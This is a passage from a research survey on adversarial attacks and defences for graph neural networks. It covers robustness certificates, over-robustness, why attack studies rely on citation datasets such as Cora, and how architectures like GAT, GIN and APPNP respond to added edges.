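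The defence built on the principle trains the GCN to keep its output stable when the features move along $\Delta X^*$ in either direction. Under the closed-form attack, it raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. The 16.0% on Cora is puzzling, because an undefended GCN kept 65.4% accuracy under the same attack and budget in the test of the two factors. The two experiments used different training sets, which may explain some of the difference. A more important limitation is that the defence was tested only against the attack used to train it. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, could move the features in other directions. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try one, so the defence remains largely untested.

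### When the correct answer changes

All these analyses assume that the target's original label is still correct after the attack. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes and two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, so each node has about as many same-class and different-class links as a paper in Cora. Each class's features scatter around its own mean, and the two means are $K$ standard deviations apart. The correct label for a new node is the one that these probabilities make most likely, given its features, its links and the other nodes' labels.

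In such a graph, each link to a member of a class multiplies a node's odds of belonging to that class by about 4.2, the ratio of the two edge probabilities. Ignoring features, a node with three links to its own class and one to the other has odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of its own class. Two more links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes them 4.2 to 1 against. A classifier that changes its prediction at that point is using the evidence correctly, but a conventional test counts the change as a successful attack.

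| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | Label changes, 1 edge | Label changes, 3 edges | Label changes, degree + 2 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

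*Best possible accuracy, and share of nodes whose most likely label changes when the attacker adds edges to the other class, from Gosch, Sturm and colleagues.*

The last column uses Nettack's usual budget. That budget is enough to change the correct answer for almost every node when features are weak, but it is rarely enough when features are strong enough to classify nodes without the links.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A changed graph is an adversarial example if the model's prediction changes although the correct answer stays the same, and an over-robust example if the prediction stays the same although the correct answer changes. To measure over-robustness, they count the edge changes a model withstands and calculate what fraction of them come after the correct answer has changed.

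For a GCN with $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, the fraction was 30.3% when the attack linked the target to the most similar nodes of the other class, and 11.4% under Nettack. Combining the GCN's predictions with the known labels of neighbouring nodes reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. A network that ignores links never changes its prediction when links change, so it looks perfectly robust in a conventional test but is over-robust whenever the links matter.

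One proof shows that accuracy and robustness need not conflict for a newly added node, provided that the test counts both kinds of error. The proof assumes that the best possible classifier is among the models considered, and it is unclear whether common GNNs can represent that classifier.

These results are harder to apply to real graphs, where nobody knows the true probabilities. On Cora-ML, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues linked each target to similar papers from one other class. Half of the papers that started with a single link kept their predicted label even with more than ten added links. The researchers suspect over-robustness in the most resistant quarter of predictions, but they could not measure it.

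An attack can change the evidence for a label without changing the correct label. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds false citations, and a fraudster who buys connections to ordinary users is still a fraudster. A defender who suspects this kind of tampering should give suspicious links less weight than the calculation does. If a criminal takes over an honest account, however, the correct label changes, and a model that keeps predicting "honest" is wrong. The random graphs show that we can't tell these cases apart by limiting an attack to a few edges. They don't show in how many of the successful attacks on Cora the model was right to change its answer. When the researchers corrected for changed labels, the ranking of models by robustness stayed the same under strong attacks but could change considerably under weak ones.

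### Certificates for changes after training

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a prediction, whereas an attack can only put an upper limit on a model's robustness.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, developed one for changes to edges. It applies to models that first score each node from its own features and then average the scores using personalised PageRank. In this scheme, node $j$'s weight for target $t$ is the share of time that a random walker spends at $j$ if it keeps jumping back to $t$. The target's lead for class $y$ over class $c$ is

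$$\sum_j \pi_{tj}(G)\,(h_{j,y}-h_{j,c}),$$

where $\pi_{tj}(G)$ is this weight and $h_{j,c}$ is node $j$'s score for class $c$. The edges affect only the weights. Finding the worst graph therefore means choosing edges that keep the walker at nodes favouring $c$ for as long as possible. This is a Markov decision process, a well-studied type of problem that a computer can solve exactly and efficiently when each node has its own limit on changes. With an additional limit for the whole graph, the method computes a bound instead. If the lead remains positive against every other class, the prediction is certified. The method doesn't cover an ordinary GCN, which applies non-linear functions between rounds of averaging.

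Randomised smoothing works with any model. It makes many noisy copies of the graph, runs the model on each, and takes the most common prediction. Two graphs that differ in only a few edges produce many of the same noisy copies, so the share of copies that receive each prediction can't differ much between them.

The noise has to suit a sparse graph. Flipping each pair of nodes in Cora with 40% probability would add nearly 1.5 million false links to a graph with 5,429 real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) uses separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. With the settings in *EvA*, 0.1% for adding and 40% for deleting, a noisy copy of Cora would gain about 3,700 links and lose about 2,200.

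Under these settings, a certified budget of "0 additions, 3 deletions" means that an attacker can delete any three edges in the graph without changing the smoothed prediction. The noise alone deletes the same three edges in $0.4^3=6.4\%$ of copies of the clean graph. After the attack, they are missing from 99.7% of copies. In the worst case, all the votes against the prediction on the clean graph fall within that 6.4%, and the prediction stays the same if slightly more than half of those copies vote for it. Votes against it can therefore make up at most about 3.2% of the total, so the guarantee holds for a node if at least 96.8% of the votes agree.

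Certifying a prediction against one deleted edge requires 80% of the copies to agree, but certifying it against one added edge requires 99.92%, because the noise adds any particular missing edge in only one copy in a thousand. The certificate is much weaker against additions, which make up most real attacks, so researchers report certified budgets for additions and deletions separately. They also estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

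### Attacks on certificates and prediction sets

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their genetic algorithm to attack these guarantees by changing what it tries to minimise. In one experiment, it tried to minimise the certified ratio, the share of nodes whose vote is high enough for a certificate. To save time, the attack redraws the noise only for the edges it has changed. They tested it on Cora-ML against a GNN called GPRGNN, which was trained on attacked graphs and smoothed with the settings above. The certificates covered three deletions.

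With a 5% budget, the share of nodes whose predictions were both correct and certified fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so an operator checking it on held-out labelled nodes would not have noticed the attack.

This is consistent with the proofs, because a certificate for the clean graph covers only graphs within three deletions of it, while a 5% budget allows dozens of changes, including additions. The attacked graph lies outside the certified region, and the operator then computes new certificates around the attacked graph instead of the clean one. Those certificates are also valid, but they guarantee only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The attack does show that an adversary can make certificates much rarer. If the operator sends uncertified cases to human reviewers, the reviewers could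 receive far more than they can handle.

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. The model returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The operator takes labelled nodes that the model did not train on and finds a threshold that the true label's score exceeds for about 90% of them. The set for each new node includes every label that scores above the threshold.

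The guarantee requires the labelled nodes and the new nodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order or grouping carries no information about their scores. An attacker who rewires the new nodes' links after calibration breaks this condition, so the guarantee does not cover such an attack. On Cora-ML, the share of sets containing the true label fell quickly as EvA's attack budget grew, but more slowly for a model trained on attacked graphs. A separate EvA attack increased the average size of the sets, which makes them less useful even when they contain the true label.

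### Certificates against poisoning

Proofs about poisoning are harder because they have to cover every model that could result from training on altered data. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) certify robustness to changed training labels for extremely wide networks, whose training can be described more simply using the neural tangent kernel. Their certificate is exact, and they find that using the graph structure improves robustness to wrong labels. The certificate works on graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* by Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), it also handles no more than 100 to 200 training labels. A related certificate for poisoned features is also restricted to infinitely wide networks. Another method from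 2025 drops that restriction, but it certifies robustness to changed features only for graph classification, and its certified accuracy against changed edges is lower than that of a network that ignores edges.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues use a simpler idea, which had worked well for images. They divide the training labels into $k$ groups, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Changing one label affects only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 of 80 models vote for a class and 19 for the runner-up. Each changed label can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 31 by two. After 15 changes the leader is still one vote ahead, so the prediction is certified against 15 changed labels. The same reasoning applies when the groups contain edges instead of labels. A hash of the nodes' features assigns each item to its group, so the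 proof assumes that the features are unaltered.

Using more groups allows more changes to be certified, up to $k/2$ for $k$ groups, but leaves each model with less data. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each model had about ten labels for seven classes, and the combined accuracy was about 40%, compared with 78.8% for an ordinary GCN. The number of edges in each group fell even faster, and beyond 50 groups the nodes had almost no connections left.

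To solve this, each model fills in its missing data. It spreads its few labels along the edges, then trains a GNN and adds the GNN's most confident predictions as further labels. When edges are missing, it connects nodes it predicts are in the same class. Each model uses only its own group's data, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote. Across three types of GNN, accuracy without an attack recovered to about 80% with divided labels, 76% with divided edges and 67% with both.

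The experiments used Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, with up to 500 groups for labels, 800 for edges and 250 for both. A network that ignores edges is immune to edge poisoning, so Gosch, Chen and colleagues consider an edge certificate useful only where the accuracy it guarantees exceeds that network's accuracy. Their certificate does so for a range of budgets on Cora-ML and Pubmed. The label certificate also works on the graph of 169,000 papers, but the edge certificate does not, because predicting so many missing edges takes too much time and memory. Both ways of filling in data rely on homophily, so heterophilous graphs would need different methods.

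## Which datasets are used, and why

Research on attacks against GNNs relies on a handful of small graphs, most of them citation networks. A table in the October 2022 version of the survey by Sun and colleagues lists the attack and defence papers that used each common dataset. It covers 64 different papers, the newest from 2020. Of these, 42 used Citeseer, 36 Cora, 20 Pubmed and 18 PolBlogs. Only two used Yelp reviews, which the survey classes as fraud-detection data, and only two used Bitcoin transactions.

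Largely the same papers used each of the popular datasets. All 36 papers that used Cora also used Citeseer, as did 17 of the 18 that used PolBlogs. Of the 64 papers, 44 (69%) used at least one of the citation networks Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed.

The table is incomplete, which makes work on security data look rarer than it was. It omits Dai and colleagues' Finance graph, a study of Android malware that used private data, a study of fake accounts on Facebook, and an early attack on graph clustering from a security conference in 2017. Even with these four added, security data would appear far less often than citation data. The table also lists one paper twice under Pubmed (the figure of 20 counts it once) and gives the Reddit graph 1,490 nodes, the same number as PolBlogs, although the Reddit graph that Li and colleagues attacked has 232,965.

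### What the graphs contain

| Dataset | A node is | An edge is | The label is | Nodes | Edges | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | a computer science paper | a citation | one of 6 fields | 3,327 | 4,732 | 42 |
| Cora | a machine learning paper | a citation | one of 7 subjects | 2,708 | 5,429 | 36 |
| Pubmed | a medical paper on diabetes | a citation | one of 3 types of diabetes | 19,717 | 44,338 | 20 |
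| PolBlogs | a US political blog | a link between blogs | liberal or conservative | 1,490 | 19,025 | 18 |
| Cora-ML | a machine learning paper | a citation | one of 7 subjects | 2,995 | 8,416 | 8 |

*The most common datasets, with sizes and paper counts from the table in Sun and colleagues.*

In Cora and Citeseer, the features record which words from a fixed list occur in each paper. The list has 1,433 words for Cora and 3,703 for Citeseer. Pubmed has only 500 features, which also reflect how often each word occurs. PolBlogs has no features, so a model can use only the links.

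Researchers who want a larger graph often use ogbn-arxiv, which contains 169,343 computer science papers in 40 subject areas, linked by about 1.16 million citations. It belongs to the Open Graph Benchmark, a 2020 collection of larger datasets. The collection also includes Products, where an edge joins two products that customers buy together and each product's label is its category.

The small citation networks are strongly homophilous. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives homophily rates of 0.80 for Cora, 0.78 for Cora-ML and 0.73 for Citeseer, compared with 0.65 for ogbn-arxiv. They are also sparse. The average paper in Cora has about four links, so an attacker can double its neighbourhood by adding four more. Both properties favour attacks on links, because the model gains a lot from the links and each node has few of them.

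The same dataset name can refer to different graphs. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each network, and many later papers did the same. This reduces Citeseer from 3,327 papers to 2,110, Cora-ML from 2,995 to 2,810 and PolBlogs from 1,490 blogs to 1,222. The papers removed from Citeseer, over a third of the total, have few or no connections to the rest. Two results "on Citeseer" may therefore come from graphs that differ in size and in how much the links help with classification.

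### The choice of data since 2020

The largest recent count of dataset use covers graph learning in general. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, as of 15 October 2026. The count excludes experiments on attacks, so it shows which datasets are current in the wider field, where attack researchers get their models and data.

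Some old graph datasets are still widely used. Ritzert compared five groups of benchmarks and looked at the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of them. The older heterophilous graphs, such as Texas and Squirrel, were the second most common group, used in 42.4% of these papers. Their faults are well known: they are small, some leak test data into training, and a network that ignores links often does as well on them as a GNN. Another old group, a collection of small graphs from the Technical University of Dortmund, has become less common.

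Ritzert collected the 885 papers by following citations from a few starting papers, so they are not a random sample. In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the method found only 63.9% of the results it should have.

Ngo and colleagues observed in 2026 that attack researchers still commonly report results on only three datasets. They call this a significant limitation and write that they know of no other area of machine learning where most results come from so few datasets. Their benchmark uses six: Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, ogbn-arxiv, and the heterophilous graphs Squirrel and Chameleon.

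Six papers from 2025 and 2026 that present new attacks illustrate the pattern, but they are too few to measure it and were not chosen at random. They are GOttack, EvA, Peng and Xu's MetaDist, the separation principle of Mafi and colleagues, PEANUT by Kohli and Sikdar, and *LiSA* (2025), which adds small groups of connected nodes to a graph. All six used Cora or Cora-ML, and at least four used Pubmed. The other data included blogs, web pages, Amazon products, Facebook pages, molecules and road traffic. None of the main experiments used data on malware, network intrusions or fraud.

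One exception is *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which attacks GNN-based fraud detectors by adding nodes and targets several fraudsters at once. Papers on defences also use a somewhat wider range of graphs. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses seven, including a Facebook network of university students, but three of the seven are Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

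### Precedent and convenience

The concentration on a few datasets comes partly from the paper that introduced the GCN, in which Kipf and Welling tested their model on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Sun and colleagues note that citation graphs were already common benchmarks for node classification. Dai and colleagues used all three datasets in 2018. This was a sensible choice because an attack is most convincing on data where the model is known to work well. On unfamiliar data, a high error rate might only mean that the GCN was a poor fit.

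This explanation for attack researchers' choice of datasets is an inference from the overlap, which isn't perfect. PolBlogs was not in the GCN paper. It became common in attack papers in particular after Zügner and colleagues used it for Nettack, which suggests that researchers also took datasets from earlier attack papers. Attack researchers adopted the GCN paper's three smaller graphs but mostly not its largest, NELL, which has 65,755 nodes and was built from facts that a program had collected from the web. Only two of the 64 papers in the survey used NELL.

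Software also made it easier to choose the same datasets. Sun and colleagues list public code from 12 papers on attacks and 14 on defences. The code for four of the attack papers and four of the defence papers is in DeepRobust, a library that can also load Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pubmed and PolBlogs by name. Someone with a new attack can compare it with several older ones on these graphs in an afternoon. To use a new dataset, they would first have to prepare the data, tune the victim models and rerun every older attack.

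Results are only partly comparable even when studies use the same dataset. Studies divide Cora's papers into training and test sets in different ways, for example, and on the clean graph the GCN that Ma, Ding and Mei attacked was about four points more accurate than Kipf and Welling's. That gap is larger than the difference between many competing attacks.

Ritzert found a similar problem across graph learning. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value already published for the same method on the same dataset. Of the individual results, 16.8% were significantly worse. Chance explains some of these cases, because the test compares each result with the best published value and does not correct for the large number of comparisons. The rates were lower for the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a public list of the best results. This suggests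 that comparability depends at least as much on a shared procedure and a public record as on shared data.

### Public labels and private security data

Experiments that measure accuracy need correct labels, and citation networks are free to download with a label for every paper. Labels for security data are harder to get. An analyst may have to take a program apart to decide whether it is malware, and a bank may learn of a fraud months later or not at all.

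Privacy also limits access to data. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that industrial data such as social networks is often sensitive. Better anonymisation might help, but they describe generating realistic anonymous graphs as an open problem, and others have used GNNs to undo anonymisation. Federated graph learning exists because organisations can't pool their data. It lets hospitals or banks train a model together without showing one another their records, as Chen and Zhou (2025) describe in *VGFL-SA*.

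But some security data is public, so private data can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues list a 2020 study of spam reviews that used three public datasets from Yelp. MalNet is a public collection of more than a million call graphs from Android programs, which show which functions call which others. UNSW-NB15 contains labelled network traffic with several kinds of attack. Researchers could have tested attacks on such data more often than they did. They usually cannot get the graph that a company's own detector runs on, with the company's labels and the detector's outputs.

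### Freedom from practical constraints

A citation network also places almost no limits on an attacker. Researchers can add an edge to Cora by changing a 0 to a 1 in a matrix, without explaining how anyone could add a citation to a paper that has already been published. By contrast, malware must still run after it is modified, and a fake review must look like something a customer would write. These limits, set by the real object behind the graph, are called problem-space constraints.

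Such constraints slow an experiment down and make its results less impressive. For example, Lei and colleagues' injection attacks on Cora lost more than half their effect when the features had to come from actual text. Very few papers on attacking citation networks impose such a requirement.

It seems likely that this freedom attracts researchers, but I know of no study that gives it as a reason.

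Sun and colleagues identify a related weakness in most attack papers, which set a budget without explaining what it would correspond to in a real application.

### Memory

The size of the datasets, as opposed to their subject, has a more concrete explanation. An attack that follows gradients normally needs a number for every pair of nodes. It needs one even for pairs with no edge, because most useful changes add an edge. For a graph with $n$ nodes and 4 bytes per number, a single table of this kind takes

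$$4n^2\ \text{bytes}.$$

Storing Cora's dense adjacency matrix at 4 bytes per entry takes $4\times 2{,}708^2$ bytes, or about 29 million. ogbn-arxiv has about 63 times as many nodes, so its matrix needs about 3,900 times as much memory.

| Dataset | Nodes | One number per pair | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 29 MB | 0.11 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
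| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

*Memory for a graph in two forms, from Geisler and colleagues; the Cora row applies the same arithmetic.*

The last column shows that the graphs themselves are small. An ordinary graphics card is enough to train a GNN on ogbn-arxiv because the model needs only the edges that exist. The attacker's table for the same graph is nearly 5,000 times as large.

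An attack also keeps several such tables in memory at once. Geisler and colleagues put the total for Pubmed at around 20 GB, about 13 times the size of one table. At the same ratio, ogbn-arxiv would need about 1.5 TB. When Ngo and colleagues tried ogbn-arxiv, two of their attacks ran out of memory. A single table for NELL would take 17 GB, which may help explain why so few attack researchers used it.

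Geisler and colleagues say that these memory requirements held the field back. In 2021, researchers often considered Pubmed a large graph, and most of the older attacks and defences barely ran on it with the 11 GB card that Geisler and colleagues used. Their attack, PR-BCD, needs only 4 MB per table for a block of a million pairs, however large the graph is.

Memory limits are therefore a good explanation for the small graphs used from 2018 to 2020, but a weaker one for those used today. Even in 2018, Dai and colleagues could run their one-edge attack on the very large Finance graph. Memory limits also don't explain why the small graphs are citation networks. When a detector classifies each program separately, each program has its own graph, and an attacker has to fit only one of them in memory at a time.

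Memory limits still affect tests of defences. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* presents a model that cleans a graph before a GNN classifies it. The model runs on ogbn-arxiv with a 24 GB card, but an adaptive gradient attack on it does not, because the attack has to store data for every edge the model processes. The defence was therefore tested on this graph only with attacks computed on a different model. The paper suggests that the attack's high memory use could count as an advantage of the defence. However, an attacker with more memory or a search that needs less could avoid this limit, so the result on the larger graph is weaker evidence of robustness than the results on the small ones.

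### The case for small shared benchmarks

Researchers can repeat experiments far more often on small graphs, which matters because results vary with the choice of training nodes, targets and starting weights. Ngo and colleagues used five splits of each dataset, three runs per split and 50 targets per run, for a total of 750 attacks per combination of method, model and budget. Judging by their timings, Nettack needs about 0.4 seconds to choose one edge for a target on Cora and about 21 minutes on ogbn-arxiv. At that rate, 750 attacks would take around five minutes on Cora and eleven days on ogbn-arxiv. The whole study included more than 453,000 experiments, which would not have been feasible if all the graphs had been large.

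Many robustness certificates also work only at this scale. Researchers can publish an attack on a model that classifies academic papers without putting anyone at risk, which may not be true of a detailed attack on a working fraud detector.

For some questions, what the data describes hardly matters. A GCN averages over neighbours in the same way whether the nodes are papers or bank accounts. If an experiment on Cora shows that dissimilar neighbours do the most harm, or that well-connected nodes are harder to attack, the averaging explains the result, and that explanation should hold for any graph with a similar structure.

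### The case against them

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that graph learning will lose relevance unless its benchmarks improve. Several of their objections also apply to attack research, although their paper does not discuss attacks.

A graph can be natural without being useful for the task. For example, it makes sense to link papers that cite each other, but a paper's wording may reveal its subject better than its citations do. One recommendation is that every benchmark include results for a model that uses only the features of each node, so that readers can see what the links contribute.

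This objection is stronger for some datasets than for others. In Kipf and Welling's tests, using the links raised accuracy far more on Cora than on Pubmed. Ritzert found that graph methods on Pubmed often did no better than the best neural network that doesn't use links. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, a small heterophilous graph of web pages, every graph method reported did worse than the best such network.

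Graphs whose links add nothing to accuracy are a more serious problem for attack research than for ordinary benchmarking. If an operator can discard the links without losing accuracy, doing so stops every attack on them, and an attack that ruins a GNN on such a graph has only damaged a model the operator didn't need. A successful attack matters more on Cora, where discarding the links would lose much of the accuracy that the GNN provides.

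Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also object that small datasets give noisy results, such as MUTAG, which has only 188 molecules and gives results that vary too widely for reliable comparisons. In targeted attacks, the noise depends more on the number of targets than on the size of the graph. With 40 targets, one target changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Repeating the experiment on a small graph reduces this noise, but it can't show whether the result holds on a different graph.

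Bechler-Speicher and colleagues credit the Open Graph Benchmark with better standards, but regard its academic citation networks as still far from important applications, so using larger citation networks would not resolve the main complaint. They propose shifting to problems such as recommendation, social networks, power grids and chip design, and running competitions in which the organisers keep the test data hidden. Hidden test data would suit attack research too, because researchers could no longer tune an attack or a defence to a familiar graph.

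### What citation data cannot test

The Cora dataset is used to test classifiers of paper topics, which nobody gains anything by evading. It therefore contains no attackers, and no record of which changes they would try, how much money or effort those would take, or when they would give up. Unlike accuracy on Cora, a detector's ordinary accuracy on fraud data partly reflects how well it copes with attackers, because the data includes people who were already trying to avoid detection.

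Every error in a citation dataset such as Cora also counts the same, because misclassifying one paper does no more harm than misclassifying another. In fraud detection, missing a large theft does more harm than missing a small one, and false alarms also do harm. Sun and colleagues describe a measure from the 2020 study of Yelp reviews that accounts for this by estimating an attack's effect on revenue. A success rate on Cora can't be converted into a similar estimate.

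Fraud is usually rare, whereas even the smallest subject in Cora has about 7% of the papers. If one account in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that labels every account honest is 99.9% accurate. An attack could hide every fraudster and lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Most global attacks on citation networks try to reduce accuracy, which would be the wrong objective for an attack on a fraud detector.

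Experiments on Cora also have no one monitoring the graph, so an attacker can make a thousand changes at once without any response. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* notes that large-scale changes to existing links can easily set off alarms in a defended system. A company might then block the accounts, ask for identification or retrain its model the next day.

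A citation network has one kind of node and one kind of link, while the graphs used in security systems often combine several, such as users, devices and payments, or programs and the functions they call. Sun and colleagues report that such mixed graphs were already used to detect malicious users, spam and financial fraud. Only one paper in their survey, the Android malware study, had examined the effect of attacks on systems that use them.

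## Which architectures are attacked, and what happens with others

The range of models in attack research is almost as narrow as the range of datasets. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, about half of the 34 attacks in the main table target a GCN, and 17 of the 31 defences protect one. GraphSAGE, the graph attention network (GAT) and the graph isomorphism network (GIN) each appear in one defence entry.

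Sun and colleagues also keep a longer list online, which Ecosyste.ms' *graph-adversarial-learning-literature* reproduces as it stood in December 2023. Of its 170 entries on attacks, 57 list a GCN as a target, and 36 of those list no other target. GraphSAGE appears in seven entries, GAT in six and GIN in two. Another 59 entries give the target only as "GNN" or "GNNs", and most of the rest concern other methods, such as community detection. The GCN's real share is probably higher than 57 in 170, because the labels are rough. For example, the projected gradient attack of Xu, Chen and colleagues is labelled "GNN", although it targeted a GCN.

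GOttack, EvA, MetaDist and the separation principle of Mafi and colleagues, all from 2025 or 2026, still had a GCN among their victims. The GCN is also the usual surrogate. Nettack, Metattack, SGA and GOttack compute their changes on its linear form, and FGA uses the full model. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* that many established attacks are based on a gradient attack on a GCN, which is then transferred to the real victim.

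### Why researchers keep choosing it

Attacks on a GCN are easy to compute. Software can compute gradients for an edge with a fractional weight without special treatment, and the GCN's linearized form lets Nettack evaluate each change quickly. GAT has no such shortcut because its attention weights depend on the features at both ends of an edge, and adding one edge changes the weights of all the node's other edges.

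A lightweight surrogate is most useful when the victim model takes a lot of compute to run. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) attacked classifiers built on large language models, but computed the adversarial changes on a GCN because querying a language model for every attempt would have taken too much compute.

Researchers also need a common baseline. According to Sun and colleagues, the standard tests for new defences became Nettack and RL-S2V, both of which had been demonstrated on GCNs. They list the focus on GCNs as a limitation of defence research, since other graph methods may be more widely used and have been studied less.

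### What other designs do with an added edge

In the toy model from the first section, a node at +1 has two neighbours at +1. Under plain averaging, one new neighbour at −3 brings the average to zero, and a second flips the label. Other architectures combine the same numbers differently.

GraphSAGE, on which the intrusion detector E-GraphSAGE builds, keeps the node's own data apart from its neighbours':

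$$h_i'=\sigma\Big(W_1h_i+W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}h_j\Big).$$

If both parts count equally in the toy model, the score is $1-0.33=0.67$ after one added edge and $1-1=0$ after two. The label flips only after the third edge, when the score is $1-1.4=-0.4$.

GraphSAGE can also average over a random sample of neighbours, but this only makes individual predictions more variable and doesn't reduce a malicious neighbour's average influence. If it draws 10 of a node's 20 neighbours, it misses a particular malicious one half the time. When it does draw that neighbour, the malicious value makes up a tenth of the average instead of a twentieth.

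GAT replaces the fixed averaging weights with learned ones. It computes a score $w_{ij}$ for each neighbour from the features of both nodes and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

If the three original nodes in the toy model each have a score of 0, a new neighbour with a score of −2 gets little weight, and the average is 0.83. If the new neighbour has a score of 1, that single edge takes the average to −0.90. Attention can therefore protect a node or expose it, and ordinary training does not specifically teach the model to give suspicious neighbours low scores.

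GIN adds up the values of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, then passes the sum through a small neural network. Each new neighbour changes the sum by the same amount, however many neighbours the node already has. Adding ten neighbours with value +1 to the toy node leaves its average at 1 but raises its sum from 3 to 13. An attacker can therefore disturb GIN by adding neighbours that resemble the existing ones, and a filter that removes links between dissimilar nodes would not catch them.

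APPNP scores each node from its own features and then spreads the scores by personalised PageRank, like the models that Bojchevski and Günnemann's certificate covers:

$$Z^{(k+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,S\,Z^{(k)}+\alpha H.$$

$H$ holds the original scores, and each step mixes a share $\alpha$ of them back in. An attacker who changes only edges after training cannot alter $H$, but the protection is modest if $\alpha$ is small. With $\alpha=0.2$ and one round of plain averaging, two added edges still flip the toy node, whose score becomes $0.8\times(-0.6)+0.2=-0.28$.

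### Eight architectures under the same attacks

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight models on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together. They retrained each model on the attacked graph and averaged ten runs. Besides models described above, they tested SGC, a GCN without the non-linear function and so almost identical to Nettack's surrogate; ChebNet, which combines data from several steps away in one layer; and AirGNN, a relative of APPNP that adjusts how much of its own features each node retains.

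| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked | Photo, clean | Photo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5% | 64.6% | 78.2% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 60.9% |
| SGC | 72.3% | 60.2% | 79.1% | 80.3% | 91.6% | 69.1% |
| ChebNet | 59.3% | 52.7% | 74.0% | 61.0% | 49.2% | 33.9% |
| GAT | 75.5% | 64.7% | 78.4% | 73.5% | 91.7% | 70.5% |
| APPNP | 76.2% | 66.0% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 92.1% | 80.2% |
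| AirGNN | 76.6% | 67.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2% | 60.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | 65.1% | 48.8% |
| GIN | 70.2% | 60.5% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 29.6% | 27.4% |

*Accuracy before and after Metattack changed 10% of the edges, from Wu, Cui and colleagues.*

Wu, Cui and colleagues recommend APPNP and AirGNN and call GraphSAGE and GIN "highly vulnerable". Their recommendation has reasonable support. APPNP lost 12 points on Amazon Photo, compared with 26 for the GCN, although it lost slightly more than the GCN on Cora.

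The second judgement confuses accuracy with robustness. GraphSAGE had the second-lowest accuracy on Cora before any attack, but then lost only 5.9 points, the smallest loss of all eight models. On Pubmed, however, it lost more than the GCN. GIN reached only 29.6% on the clean Amazon Photo graph, which has eight classes, so it had learned little there and its small loss doesn't measure its robustness. All models trained for 200 epochs, which may not have suited some designs.

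The results for Nettack are harder to interpret. With two changes per target on Pubmed, GCN, AirGNN and GIN scored between 28% and 30%, while the other five models scored between 74% and 78%, close to their accuracy on the clean graph. Such a large gap between otherwise similar models seems more likely to reflect a difference in measurement than in robustness. On Amazon Photo, GIN scored 42.9% under Nettack, which is higher than its accuracy without an attack.

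### Graph transformers

In the models discussed so far, nodes exchange data along edges. In a graph transformer, each node instead uses data from every other node, with learned attention weights. Attention alone does not account for the graph's structure, so most of these models add positional encodings, which are extra inputs that describe a node's position in the graph.

Foth and colleagues designed the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers. Many positional encodings are defined only for edges that are either present or absent, so gradient-based attacks cannot be applied to them directly. The researchers replaced each such encoding with a version that also accepts fractional edges. The new version had to give the same output as the original on any graph without fractional edges, change continuously between such graphs, and add little computation.

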